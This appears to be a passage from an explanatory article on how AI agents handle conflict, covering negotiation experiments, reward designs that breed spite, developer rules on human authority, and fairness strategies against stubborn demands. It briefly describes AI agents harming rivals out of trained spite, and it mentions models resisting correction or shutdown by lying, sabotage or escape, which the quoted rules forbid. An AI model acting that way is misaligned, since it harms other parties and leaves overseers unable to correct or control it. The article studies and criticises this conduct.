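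The researchers tested contracts that allowed such payments, but the results were often very unequal. In 39 percent of these games, only one player was promised any points. Enforcement makes the players keep a deal, but they still have to find one that the stronger player has a reason to sign. The study used small or older models, each playing against a copy of itself, so stronger models may find better deals.

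### Training that does not reward spite

None of these remedies helps much if an AI is spiteful, and rewarding an AI for beating its opponents can make it spiteful. Clifton proposes finding and removing training environments that have this effect, as long as doing so doesn't make the AI less competitive.

An AI rewarded for scoring above its rivals' average has less incentive to harm any one rival when there are many. If its reward is its own score minus that of a single rival, making the rival lose 3 points raises the reward as much as earning 3 points. If the developers instead subtract the average score of 100 rivals, making one of them lose 3 points raises the reward by only 0.03. Rewarding the AI for its own score alone removes this incentive, although the AI may still harm a rival to get something it wants.

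Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4.8 in the simulated business suggests that changing the training can work, although a model that has not learned to resist hostile agents may be easier to exploit. Clifton also recommends looking directly for conflict-prone behaviour, by putting AIs in situations designed to provoke it and examining their internal workings.

### What developers tell their models about disagreement

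Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should treat people who disagree. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to act, where feasible, in ways that people with very different worldviews could reasonably accept, though this doesn't mean being bland or pleasing everyone. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but should not represent their interests. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on neutrality. It tells the model to have no agenda of its own and to be willing to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

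Both documents also protect human authority. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in what it considers wrong, but it must not resist correction or shutdown by lying, sabotaging its work or trying to escape. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions, and those above users' instructions. It also forbids the model to pursue its own survival as a goal. Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal. Under the draft, a model must fail at a task if it can succeed only by working around the rules.

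These rules address conflicts between an AI and the people in charge of it, but they don't determine who should win when people disagree. If one assistant obeys the clinics official and another obeys the schools official, the assistants will still want different budgets, and they will need either a deal or someone with authority over both, such as the team leads in the experiments with Claude.

Edelman and colleagues also doubt that written principles are enough, because vague ones fail in situations their writers did not foresee. They want AI systems to represent the reasons behind people's values. Someone who defends free speech because it helps people find the truth can then argue with someone who would limit it to protect people's dignity, and either may change their mind. A system that records only which policy each person prefers gives them nothing to discuss. The researchers acknowledge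 that their approach is still mostly theoretical.

### Training models to negotiate

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to settle disputes between opposing values. They wrote 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposing characters, such as one who wants to cut costs and one who wants the highest quality. Two copies of the model played the characters and had up to seven rounds to agree. Another model scored their solution from 0 to 5 for how well it served a set of general values that included knowledge and benevolence. If the copies failed to agree, they scored 0.

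During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91 to 97 percent, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. A separate judge model preferred the trained model's solutions to the original's in about 60 percent of cases. The researchers also trained a model on the same general values without negotiation. The judge preferred that model's solutions to the original's only about 40 percent of the time, so training on the values alone did not make the model better at settling disputes.

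Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. In one dilemma, a therapist learns that a client committed a crime for which someone else is in prison. One character wants to protect the client's confidence, and the other wants to free the innocent prisoner. The trained model proposed guiding the client towards confessing voluntarily. This satisfies both characters if the client agrees, but otherwise the therapist must still choose between keeping the confidence and trying to free the prisoner.

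### Does accommodation reward the stubborn?

A model that scores nothing unless it reaches an agreement may learn to accept almost any terms. The copies in this study trained only against each other, so they never met a rival that refused to compromise. Stubbornness was an advantage in CT-Bench. When the player who could cross alone made take-it-or-leave-it offers, it secured an average of 7.4 points more than it promised to give. Kavka feared that this kind of advantage would make uncompromising people more common.

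Moral trade has the same weakness. Ord notes that someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start eating it in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. He replies that vegetarians would stop making such offers if they believed the offers did more harm than good. This is only partly reassuring, because each vegetarian might find one more payment worth making even though the payments together encouraged many people to keep eating meat until they were paid to stop.

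An agent can discourage unreasonable demands without refusing every compromise. Clifton points to a rule that Yudkowsky proposed for agents with different ideas of fairness. Suppose the clinics AI considers an even split of 100 fair, the schools AI demands 60, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If the clinics AI accepts the demand with a probability of 0.8, the schools AI gets 48 on average, less than the 50 it could have had by asking for half.

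The drawback is that they both get nothing one time in five. But the clinics AI can accept smaller demands more often. If the schools AI sincerely believes that 52 is fair, the clinics AI can accept 95 percent of the time, which gives schools an average of 49.4. Schools still gain nothing by asking for more than half, and two agents whose ideas of fairness are this close fail to agree only one time in twenty.
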